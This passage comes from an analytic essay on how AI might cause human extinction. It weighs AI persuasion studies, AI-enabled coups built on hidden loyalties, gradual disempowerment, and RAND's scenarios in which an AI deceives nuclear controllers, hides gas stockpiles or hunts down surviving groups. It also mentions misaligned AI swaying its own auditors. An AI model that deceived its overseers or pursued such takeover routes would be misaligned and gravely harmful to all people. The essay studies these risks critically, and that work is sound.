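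|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and later practised against the AI that had beaten them. The best could win £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans.

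AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when their partner was telling them falsehoods.

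In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked with AI gave an average of 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more than the control group.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 of the earlier participants again, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

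Changing an opinion about one policy is also a much smaller step than giving up control of a government. The participants were paid volunteers talking with strangers, and the researchers did not test higher-stakes decisions such as how to vote or whether to follow public-health rules. But the fading is less reassuring when a decision is hard to reverse, because the persuasion has to last only until someone signs a contract or casts a vote. The researchers also do not know whether repeated conversations would make the effects last longer or add up.

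Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI systems with the wrong aims could influence the people who audit them. That seems a more serious danger than a mass campaign to persuade the public, because misleading a few auditors might be enough for humans to lose control. Everyone would still be alive at that point, and any deaths would depend on what the systems did next.

### Toby Walsh's most likely scenario

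In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, responded with a ranking of five scenarios, republished in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*. From least to most probable, they were:

1. a superintelligence uses a method that humans cannot imagine;
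2. a superintelligence turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips because someone told it to make them;
3. a superintelligence makes and releases a new bioweapon;
4. AI starts a nuclear war, or gives the military false intelligence that leads to one;
5. humans destroy themselves after AI has weakened their society.

In the scenario he considers most likely, AI causes huge job losses, spreads misinformation, divides people politically and gives them artificial companions in place of human relationships. Society then breaks down, and slowly "we'd stop being able to support human life at any scale".

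He describes the last step only in that sentence, and he does not say what people would die of. Hunger is the obvious cause, since cities depend on trade and transport, but subsistence farmers depend on them much less, and Rodriguez expected humanity to survive far worse disasters. Walsh gives no reason why political division or lonely people in cities would stop farmers elsewhere from growing food.

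His other scenarios make the gap more obvious. He says that a virus would have great difficulty killing everyone, because viruses that spread easily are typically less deadly, and that a nuclear war might kill about half of humanity. Yet he ranks social breakdown above both, even though it would destroy far less than a nuclear war. He also says that the list runs roughly from the vaguest scenario to the most precise, but he names famine as the main cause of death in a nuclear war and gives no cause of death for his final scenario. The ranking makes more sense as a judgement about which kind of trouble is most likely to begin, and he may well be right about that.

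### A ruler who needs nobody

An oppressive regime might seem more likely than manipulated news to end the human species, since governments have killed millions of people on purpose. The Center for AI Safety's list included such regimes under value lock-in, the permanent entrenchment of a set of rulers or values.

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks, the economist Bryan Caplan considered whether a stable totalitarian government could ever rule the whole world. In a 2005 Econlib post about the planned chapter, he wrote that the best thing one could say about the main totalitarian regimes was that they had not lasted very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death.

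In both countries, conditions improved after a ruler died and others took over. AI might make that less likely if it could keep enforcing a dead ruler's orders. AI could also make it easier to take power in the first place. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers future systems that outperform the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks, and identifies three things that would make a coup easier.

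- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems, which would then appear to serve everyone while secretly serving one person.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful AI, and with it an enormous advantage in planning and weapons.

The researchers think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. In the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson discussed three forms it could take. Plotters could turn existing armed forces against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to remove the limits on their power.

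The summary *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators today rely on soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and those people can refuse. A general who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to consider whether they will obey. If machines did the fighting, that obstacle would disappear.

A ruler would also lose a practical reason to keep the population alive. A dictator who depends on farmers for food and workers for taxes harms himself if too many of them die. If machines grew the food and ran the factories, he could let millions starve without losing anything he needed. This makes mass killing under a future tyranny easier to imagine than it was under Stalin or Mao.

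An oppressive regime still does not lead to extinction, because the ruler is human too. Someone who seizes power to enjoy it wants to go on living, and will probably want family, friends and doctors to live as well. A ruler who kept only a handful of people alive, far fewer than Rodriguez thought a safe recovery would need, might still end the species a generation later. But anyone who proposes this has to explain why the ruler would kill nearly everyone when he could easily spare them, and why he would not care whether his own descendants survived.

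An oppressive regime could still lead to extinction if its ruler started a nuclear war with a rival, though the weapons would then be the cause of death. It could also do so if he lost control of the AI systems that put him in power, in which case he might die with everyone else. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* thought a ruler could easily lose control this way, since someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it and could not easily use other people to keep it under control. The coup would then be one way for an AI takeover to begin, and the explanation of how everyone dies would have to come from the takeover.

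### How much can a risk factor add?

Manipulated news and tyranny therefore look like risk factors for extinction that could not cause it alone. This description fits manipulated news very well, because the deaths in all three routes come from nuclear war, disease, or whatever an AI system or its owners do after gaining power.

Tyranny could cause human extinction without another hazard only if a ruler wanted every human dead, including himself, and had machines that could hunt down survivors. Such a ruler would be very different from past dictators, who wanted subjects to rule, and neither Caplan's posts nor the summary of the coup research describes anyone with that aim.

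A risk factor can still matter a great deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a major nuclear war this century is 1%, that manipulated news raises it to 1.5%, and that such a war has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the species. The added risk of extinction is the increase in the chance of war multiplied by the chance that the war leaves no survivors:

0.005 × 0.001 = 0.000005, or 5 in a million

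Manipulation might also make the war harder to survive, for example by destroying the trust that people need to share food afterwards. In the last row of the table, manipulation is assumed to double the chance of extinction after a war.

| Situation | Chance of war | Chance that war causes extinction | Overall risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 in a million |
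| War becomes likelier | 1.5% | 1 in 1,000 | 15 in a million |
| War becomes likelier and harder to survive | 1.5% | 2 in 1,000 | 30 in a million |

Manipulation raises the risk of extinction by half in one case and triples it in the other, but the risk remains small because so few wars of this kind would kill everyone. If the chance of extinction after a war were 1 in 10, the same increase in the chance of war would add 500 in a million to the risk of extinction. Better research on persuasion cannot settle which figure is closer, because the chance of extinction after a war depends on smoke, crops and food stores.

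By the same figures, manipulated news deserves attention even if it hardly affects the chance of extinction. If the war killed a billion people, raising its chance by half a percentage point would add 5 million deaths on average (0.005 × 1 billion). The added chance of extinction would account for only about 42,000 deaths on average among the 8.3 billion people alive today. Nearly all of the danger to people now living therefore comes from catastrophes that leave survivors, though counting the future generations that extinction would prevent could give a very different total.

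AI's influence on information, or an oppressive world government, could also lower the risk. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) warns that disinformation could make crises between great powers more frequent, but notes that AI tools could also make people better informed, for instance by helping them check where content came from. A world government, even a tyrannical one, would have no rival state to fight, so it might make nuclear war less likely. Caplan, however, warned in another Econlib post (2008) that people who turn to world government to deal with global catastrophic risks could be preparing the way for totalitarianism, which he considered the greater threat.

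### Tyranny without extinction

A world tyranny that could never fall would still be an existential catastrophe, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* treats it as a problem in its own right. The last step in a pathway to that outcome must explain why nobody ever regains their freedom, just as the last step in a pathway to extinction must explain why nobody survives. The regimes Caplan discussed either fell or became milder within decades. AI makes permanence more plausible, because machines do not desert and might keep enforcing the same rules after the founder dies. But the regime would still have to avoid disputes over who commands the machines, and its systems would have to keep working as intended for as long as humanity might otherwise have lasted.

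Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He acknowledged that this involved guesswork. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% per century. The scenario also requires humanity to survive, since a government cannot rule for a thousand years without people.

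## Could people lose the power to govern themselves and then die out?

A tyrant who used AI to seize power would still want to stay alive himself. Several researchers have described a slower process that doesn't require anyone to seize power. Firms, governments and ordinary people hand one job after another to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, until humans have no real say in what happens to them. Cristianini described this outcome as the inability to self-govern. It is not the same as extinction, but some accounts of it also describe how people would die.

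### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, introduced the best-known version of the argument. It has six steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting or boycotting a company, and partly because these institutions cannot work without human labour and thought.
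3. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role. Institutions then no longer need people, and people's deliberate acts carry less weight.
4. AI systems pursue whatever the institutions already reward, such as profit, more effectively than people did, even where this harms people.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to the others.
6. People can no longer command resources or influence events, and perhaps cannot keep themselves alive.

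The second step is the least familiar. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because they want wages, whether or not they care about coffee drinkers, and people can pay for it because they earn wages themselves. If AI did all of this work, most people would lose their wages, and firms would lose their main reason to make what people want.

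States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments built schools partly because they needed skilled workers and willing armies, and in South Korea and Taiwan this investment helped turn autocracies into democracies. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would have less reason to educate people or listen to them. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to work out which laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

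Culture has had a similar safeguard. A community that adopts a very destructive belief tends to lose out to its rivals, which leaves fewer people to spread the belief. If AI systems wrote and passed on most of what people read, a belief could spread widely while ruining the lives of those who held it.

In this account, each AI system may do exactly what its owner asked, and none has to plot against anyone. People go along with the process because a firm that keeps humans in charge loses business to one that doesn't, and a cautious state falls behind its rivals. Attempts to correct the problem can also make it worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would rely for that income on a state that no longer needed them.

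The best present-day evidence for the argument comes from rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income from oil or other resources. Kulveit and colleagues note that such governments are less answerable to their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and recommends taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to do so. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both are fairly rich, and their rulers spend oil money on schools and hospitals even though citizens have little say in government. The comparison therefore supports the claim about lost influence much better than any claim about deaths. However, these rulers still need human soldiers and workers, so their behaviour doesn't show what a state that needed nobody would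 do.

People can rely on AI without being disempowered. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people delegate decisions all the time while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. By their definition, disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining their influence.

### From powerlessness to death

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people may be richer than they are today, but most economic activity has nothing to do with them. The researchers compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have flourished in some ways with modern tools while remaining marginal in the countries around them. If people could never recover their influence, this would be an existential catastrophe, even though it wouldn't kill anyone.

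In the more severe case, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable. Businesses might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on, because other customers were more profitable. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", but they do not trace the process to extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turned their economic scenario into a flowchart in which AI spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. The flowchart stops there, at about the same point as the original scenario.

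High prices alone could not starve everyone, because subsistence farmers grow much of what they eat. They would go hungry only if someone took or ruined their land or water. That might happen. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who warned that people could become too weak to defend their property rights. But for humanity to die out this way, AI-run businesses would have to take or ruin the land nearly everywhere, including places where it is worth very little.

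### Collapse through many small harms

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different slow process, in which society breaks down. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, one abrupt, enormous event causes it, such as a superintelligence turning the world's resources into paperclips. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society over the years, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

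She illustrates the second idea with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth, and forgeries have made public debate almost impossible. Household devices are easy to hack, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and distrust hinders repairs. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

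The story explains why a society might fail to cope with a shock it could once have absorbed, but not why everyone would die. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending the species by arguing that the modern world is much more connected. COVID-19, for example, began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but the people who depend least on those connections would suffer least from losing them. A long blackout would also shut down most AI systems, so the survivors would probably not have to contend with them.

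Her conclusion does not require extinction, because she counts an unrecoverable decline as an existential catastrophe. She would still have to show that the survivors could never rebuild, and the story only suggests that they might not be able to.

### Automated firms that use up air and water

The AI researcher Andrew Critch did supply a last step to extinction. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person, company or machine is responsible. The main one goes as follows.

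1. Technology companies sell software that can manage a business, and managers find that it can do almost all of their work.
2. Firms that don't use the software fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry.
3. Highly automated firms in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing trade mostly with one another. Together they form a "production web" that can keep going without anything from outside.
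4. Within a few years, software and robots replace almost all of these firms' human workers, who receive generous payoffs.
5. The firms sell people a great many cheap goods. Regulators cannot follow what the firms are doing, and courts see little harm to consumers.
6. People realise that the firms' aims are incompatible with human survival, but by then the factories are well defended and people depend on them.
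7. The firms use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, until nobody can live.

Critch varied the details to show that they hardly matter. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Some people ask their governments to shut the firms down, but the governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the firms and everyone who relies on them.

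He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, no matter who is in front. Similarly, shutting down one company might achieve little while competition kept pushing the rest in the same direction.

Oxygen is the most important item in the last step because nobody could live for long without it, whereas people without farmland might live by fishing and people without clean rivers might collect rain. Critch does not say what the firms would do with so much oxygen, how fast they would use it, or how long the supply would last. He also assumes the firms have the wrong aims. Their software learned from what had made businesses productive, and nobody knows exactly what it is now trying to achieve. Without that assumption, human shareholders could presumably tell their companies to stop using up the oxygen.

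### Industrial dehumanization

Critch returned to the idea in 2024 and added dates and probabilities. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, he put humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at about 15% and divided the other 85% into two parts.

- There is a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do any mental work a human can, and die out as a result.
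- There is a further 50% chance that people survive this stage but gradually give up control of the Earth to AGI, and then die from pollution, the exhaustion of resources, armed conflict or all three.

He calls the second process "industrial dehumanization". He thinks it would most likely become unavoidable between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. The two probabilities imply that if humanity survives the first stage, it still has about a 77% chance of dying out in the second (0.50 ÷ 0.65).

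Since 2021, Critch has mainly changed his explanation of why nobody stops it. He now expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept machines as humanity's successors, an attitude he calls "successionism". He bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, from which he estimates that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel this way. Successionists would gain power as the economy became less human, until they too died. In this account, AI systems might perfectly obey owners who don't mind if humanity ends.

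Conversations of this kind are weak evidence of what people would do. Someone who says that humanity deserves to be replaced may still object when the water runs out. Critch also has to explain how a small minority would overcome everyone else. One reader replied that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction, so the harder task might be getting them to agree that it was coming. Another asked why AI advanced enough to run the whole economy would not kill people sooner in some other way. Critch agreed that an early loss of control is the more likely cause of extinction within a decade, which leaves the slower process as a risk for the years after that.

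### The four accounts against the checklist

| Question | Kulveit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh | Critch, 2021 | Critch, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it? | AI does most work better or more cheaply than people | Many smaller harms, then a cyberattack | Competing firms adopt management software | Firms automate whole industries, and some people welcome the result |
| By what means do people die? | They may be unable to obtain necessities | Not stated, apart from wars and failing services | They run out of farmland, water and oxygen | Pollution, exhausted resources or armed conflict |
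| How does it reach everyone? | Competition spreads AI worldwide; how the deaths spread is not stated | Failures pass through connected systems | The air and water fail everywhere | Not stated |
| Why do people fail to stop it? | Anyone who holds back loses to rivals, and protest loses its force | Distrust and crises at home prevent cooperation | They notice late and depend on the firms | A growing and powerful minority does not want to |
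| Why does no group survive and recover? | Not stated | Not stated | Nobody can live without oxygen; how it runs out is not stated | Not stated |
| Over what period? | Not stated | Years of decline, then a collapse set in 2040 | Not stated | The last deaths come between 2040 and 2050 |
| What could be observed? | AI's share of income and of major business decisions | Growing fragility in connected systems | Firms that trade mainly with one another | Industries that serve people shrink beside those that serve machines |

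All four accounts explain why people would lose control much better than they explain why nobody would survive. Critch's 2021 story comes closest to a complete pathway, and his 2024 account has the clearest timetable.

Researchers have started to look for early signs of this process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied real conversations for signs that chatbots distorted users' view of reality or led them to judgements that were not truly their own. Such effects could spread through the economy because people working with AI may outcompete people working alone. If AI has quietly changed the values behind their work, more and more of the economy will reflect those values. Finding these effects would be evidence about the early steps of the process, but not about whether people would eventually die out.

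### An illustration: waste heat

A calculation can show what it would take for industry to make the planet uninhabitable. It is only an illustration and does not come from Critch. It uses heat because the physics is straightforward and nearly all the energy machines consume ends up as heat.

The world uses roughly 620 exajoules of energy a year, or about 20 terawatts. Sunlight arrives above the atmosphere at about 1,361 watts per square metre, and the Earth blocks a disc of about 127.5 million square kilometres. Clouds, ice and the ground reflect about 30% of it, so the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts. Industry would have to grow 600-fold to release a tenth as much heat, or 12,000 terawatts. The time this takes, in years, is

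ln(600) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

| Yearly growth in energy use | Time to reach a tenth of absorbed sunlight | Time to equal all absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, close to the pace of recent decades | 320 years | 440 years |
| 10% | 67 years | 91 years |
| 30% | 24 years | 33 years |

A warm body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. To radiate 10% more heat, the Earth would need an absolute temperature about 2.4% higher, since the fourth root of 1.1 is about 1.024. That is a rise of about 6 °C from the temperature at which the planet radiates to space (about 255 kelvin), or about 7 °C from its surface temperature (about 288 kelvin).

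This would be a disaster for farming, and feedbacks such as extra water vapour in the air would probably more than double the warming. It would still not cause extinction, because people could probably survive near the poles. About 50 million years ago, the Earth was more than 10 °C warmer than it is now, and mammals lived in the Arctic. But if growth continued until industry released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun, the planet would warm by about 50 °C even before feedbacks, and no unprotected group could survive anywhere.

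The result depends on the growth rate. At 2% a year, people would have centuries to respond, while at 30% the more severe stage would follow the milder one within nine years. At that rate there would also be little warning, because ten years before the added heat warmed the planet by 6 to 7 °C, it would have warmed it by only about half a degree.

Even 30% annual growth in energy use would be too slow for Critch's dates if heat were the only cause. Growth at that rate from 2026 would bring the world to the 6 to 7 °C stage in about 2050. Energy use would have to grow by about 44% a year to equal all absorbed sunlight by then.

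The calculation also assumes that the energy is new to the Earth's surface, as it would be from nuclear fusion or solar panels in space. Panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. But at 20% efficiency, they would have to cover more than twice the Earth's land area to produce 12,000 terawatts. An economy that relied on them would run out of land, including farmland, long before waste heat became the main danger. So industrial growth could physically kill everyone, but it is harder to explain why the growth would be so fast and why nobody would stop it.

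### Could owners, voters and governments stop it?

People might lose their jobs and still keep legal claims on what machines produce, as shareholders, landowners and citizens. Retired people already live on claims like these. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about liability for AI agents, argues that someone must receive the returns from automation, so governments can tax those returns and support people who lose their jobs. It also argues that humans will keep "the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI".

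Kulveit and colleagues answer that legal claims depend on institutions that have their own reasons to honour them. They cite Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning property therefore does not guarantee lasting influence, but the landowners did not starve. Even a tiny share of a vastly larger economy could feed everyone, so people's legal claims would have to become almost worthless before people died. That could happen if AI systems gained the right to own property and used it to change the law, or if a state stopped enforcing people's rights.

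Governments could also halt an industry that was poisoning the air. Critch argues that they would act too late and would fear both civil war and their competitors. Kulveit and colleagues likewise think that limits on AI will mostly delay the problem, because they reduce profits and fail if some countries refuse to adopt them. These arguments are convincing for the early stages, when each step brings cheap goods and the harm is hard to see, but less so for the last ones. A government that tolerates unemployment to keep up with its rivals has no such reason to tolerate suffocation, which would kill its own members. Critch's story therefore works only if people lose the ability to stop the firms before most of them see why they should, which fast growth makes more plausible.

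People might also use AI to defend their interests. A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes AI that extends its user's abilities, more like artificial legs than a chair carried by others. People with such systems might keep up with the machines. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest developing AI delegates to speak for people, but they do not think that making each system obedient would be enough. Millions of systems could each serve their owners well while competition between them produced a result that no owner wanted, just as skilled fishing crews can together empty a sea of fish. The delegates would therefore have to negotiate and enforce agreements. Nobody knows yet whether they could, or whether poor people would have delegates as good as those of large companies.

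### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for describing societies that barely resist as they move towards disaster. He argues that both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. For example, people who expect to lose their livelihoods may form movements and change the law before that happens. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers' beliefs about a bank help determine whether it fails. He also borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people may or may not walk through.

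The criticism applies to Kasirzadeh's story, in which unrest only adds to the chaos. It applies less to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, protests and revolution and explain why AI could make each of them weaker. Surveillance, for example, could identify organisers early. But they tend to assume that AI will weaken resistance before people seriously resist. If workers organised while firms and armies still needed them, they could win protections that would be much harder to win later.

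Jedlička expects the approach of very advanced AI to cause a "social singularity", an upheaval that includes serious conflict. If he is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but he does not show how the conflict would turn out or claim that resistance would make the future safe.

### Is this a danger of its own?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether the process is a separate danger. Its writer knows of no version that leaves every human powerless, does not depend on misaligned AI, and is as plausible as an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners keep their power, so a few people remain very powerful. A commenter on the forum version of *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar point, and thinks the argument about concentrated power is more likely to be sound than the one about everyone losing power.

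Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition can override what owners want, since an owner who insists on making decisions personally will lose to one who does not. This is a good reason to think everyone might lose power, but a much weaker reason to think everyone would die, because an owner who would give up control of a company to stay in business has no use for the business once the air runs out. Competition alone does not explain why the machines keep going after people start to die, but Critch's two accounts each add an assumption that can. In the 2021 account, the firms' software had aims that nobody intended, and in the 2024 account, some of the owners did not mind dying.

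## What did RAND find when it asked how an AI could kill everyone?

Most accounts of slow disempowerment describe how people might lose control in much more detail than how they would die. In May 2025, RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, leaving aside whether it would try.

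### How the study worked

Vermeer, a physical scientist, described the RAND project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, were sceptical about the danger and doubted that forecasts of the chance of extinction helped governments reduce it. So they tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected the hypothesis to hold because humans are adaptable, numerous and spread across the planet.

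RAND examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change. A collapse of society, however severe, did not count unless every human being died. This standard comes close to what Cristianini had asked for, since it requires both a cause of death and a reason why nobody survives.

One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one among three dangers would not prove it, because an AI might use a fourth. The word "conclusively" also requires very strong evidence of a threat from machines that do not exist yet.

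### Nuclear war

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the RAND report at length, lists three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might give AI a part in the decision to launch. AI might deceive the people who make that decision, with either political messages or false technical data. Or it might gain control of the weapons without permission.

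The researchers found no plausible way for any of these to cause human extinction. Vermeer gives three reasons, which hold even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads that nine countries have.

- People are too numerous and too scattered for the explosions to hit them all.
- Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs.
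- There are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's usable farmland with radiation.

The comparison with the asteroid is reassuring only if people could survive an impact of that size. Some of the scholars in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review believe they could.

Hunger would probably kill far more people than the explosions. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) modelled how soot would reduce harvests, fishing and livestock, and estimated over 5 billion deaths after a war between Russia and the United States and more than 2 billion after a war between India and Pakistan. Even the larger figure leaves over a billion people alive. In a later RAND assessment of global catastrophic risks, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) also concluded that nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction.

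These conclusions apply to the weapons that exist now. A reader of the forum post *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* argued that more weapons, or different ones, could make extinction much more likely, and the writer accepted the point and agreed to limit the claim to present risks. Governments had more than 70,000 warheads during the Cold War. An AI that controlled enough factories might build up a larger arsenal before using it, but that would give people more time to notice.

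### Engineered disease

RAND was less confident about disease. Vermeer's team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. But Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, and even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave far more than that.

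The main obstacle is that some communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way. It would also have to keep working after most of humanity had died. At present, the power stations and data centres that AI depends on would almost certainly shut down without people to run them, so the attack could disable the AI before it had killed everyone.

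The researchers could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but concluded that they "cannot rule out the possibility". That is weaker than Vermeer's description of pandemics as a "plausible extinction threat", though the two are compatible. The researchers found a means that could kill almost everyone, but no demonstrated way to reach the rest.

### Heating the planet

The third scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Industry can make greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide, some of which stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit to live. He argues that carbon dioxide alone would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles as the planet warmed.

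This would solve the problem of isolated groups, because gases mix through the whole atmosphere and the AI would not have to find anyone. The report called the scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but said it was unclear how AI would help bring it about.

Vermeer's article does not show how he reached that amount, and a rough calculation suggests that it is too low. For each million tonnes in the air, the most potent greenhouse gas in wide industrial use traps about 0.022 watts of extra heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps nearly 4 watts and eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C, or roughly 0.75 °C per watt. For 300 million tonnes of the stronger gas, that gives:

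300 × 0.022 = 6.6 watts per square metre

6.6 × 0.75 = about 5 °C

A rise of 5 °C would be a catastrophe, but people could still live near the poles. To kill everyone, the AI would need several times as much gas, unless the warming set off much stronger feedbacks than this estimate includes. The mechanism still works in principle, because more gas would keep heating the planet.

Making that much gas would be hard to hide. The most potent of these gases consist mostly of fluorine, and industry gets most of its fluorine from a mineral called fluorspar. Mines produce about 9 million tonnes of fluorspar a year, roughly half of it fluorine by weight. Even 300 million tonnes of gas would use about 50 years of that output.

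Scientists can also detect some of these gases in the air. MIT's *China-based emissions of three potent climate-warming greenhouse gases spiked in past decade* describes two studies that used atmospheric measurements to identify rising emissions of perfluorocarbons, which can last for up to tens of thousands of years. But these measurements only detect gas that has already escaped. The Sociable describes an AI that quietly stockpiles the gases and then releases them together. Atmospheric measurements might provide little warning of that, so people would have to notice the mines and factories instead.

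### Using several means together

RAND examined each danger separately but acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine them. If an AI followed a pandemic with nuclear attacks on the surviving communities, the disease would not have to kill more than 99% of people by itself. Survivors would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so the species might die out even if enough people remained to rebuild the population.

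A comment on the forum post *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* describes another combination. The commenter does not consider nuclear war a direct extinction risk, but says it could both lead governments to release biological weapons and damage the defences against them.

These combinations weaken the argument that some people would survive, especially where RAND assumed that isolated groups would outlast a disease. They are also harder to carry out, because an AI would need control of nuclear weapons as well as the means to cause a pandemic, and it would have to find the survivors before it could target them.

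The table applies the checklist to the three scenarios as Vermeer and the quoted parts of the report describe them.

| Question | Nuclear war | Engineered disease | Industrial gases |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it? | An AI sets out to end the species | An AI sets out to end the species | An AI sets out to end the species |
| By what means do people die? | Explosions, radiation and famine | Infection, then other means for those who escape it | Heat |
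| How does it reach everyone? | It does not | The AI spreads it worldwide, then pursues isolated groups | The gases mix through the atmosphere |
| Why do people fail to stop it? | The AI deceives or bypasses those who control the weapons | It deceives people and hides its preparations | It hides the manufacturing |
| Why does no group survive and recover? | Some groups probably survive | Not shown | Nowhere stays habitable, given enough gas |
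| Over what period? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| What could be observed? | AI gaining access to nuclear command | AI gaining access to laboratories and robots | Unexplained mining and chemical production |

### What an AI would need

The researchers identified four things that an AI would need in all three scenarios. They concluded that the attempt would fail if any one of them were missing. The four can therefore serve as warning signs.

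1. **The aim of causing extinction.** Killing everyone takes a long series of deliberate steps, and the AI would have to keep going after society had collapsed.
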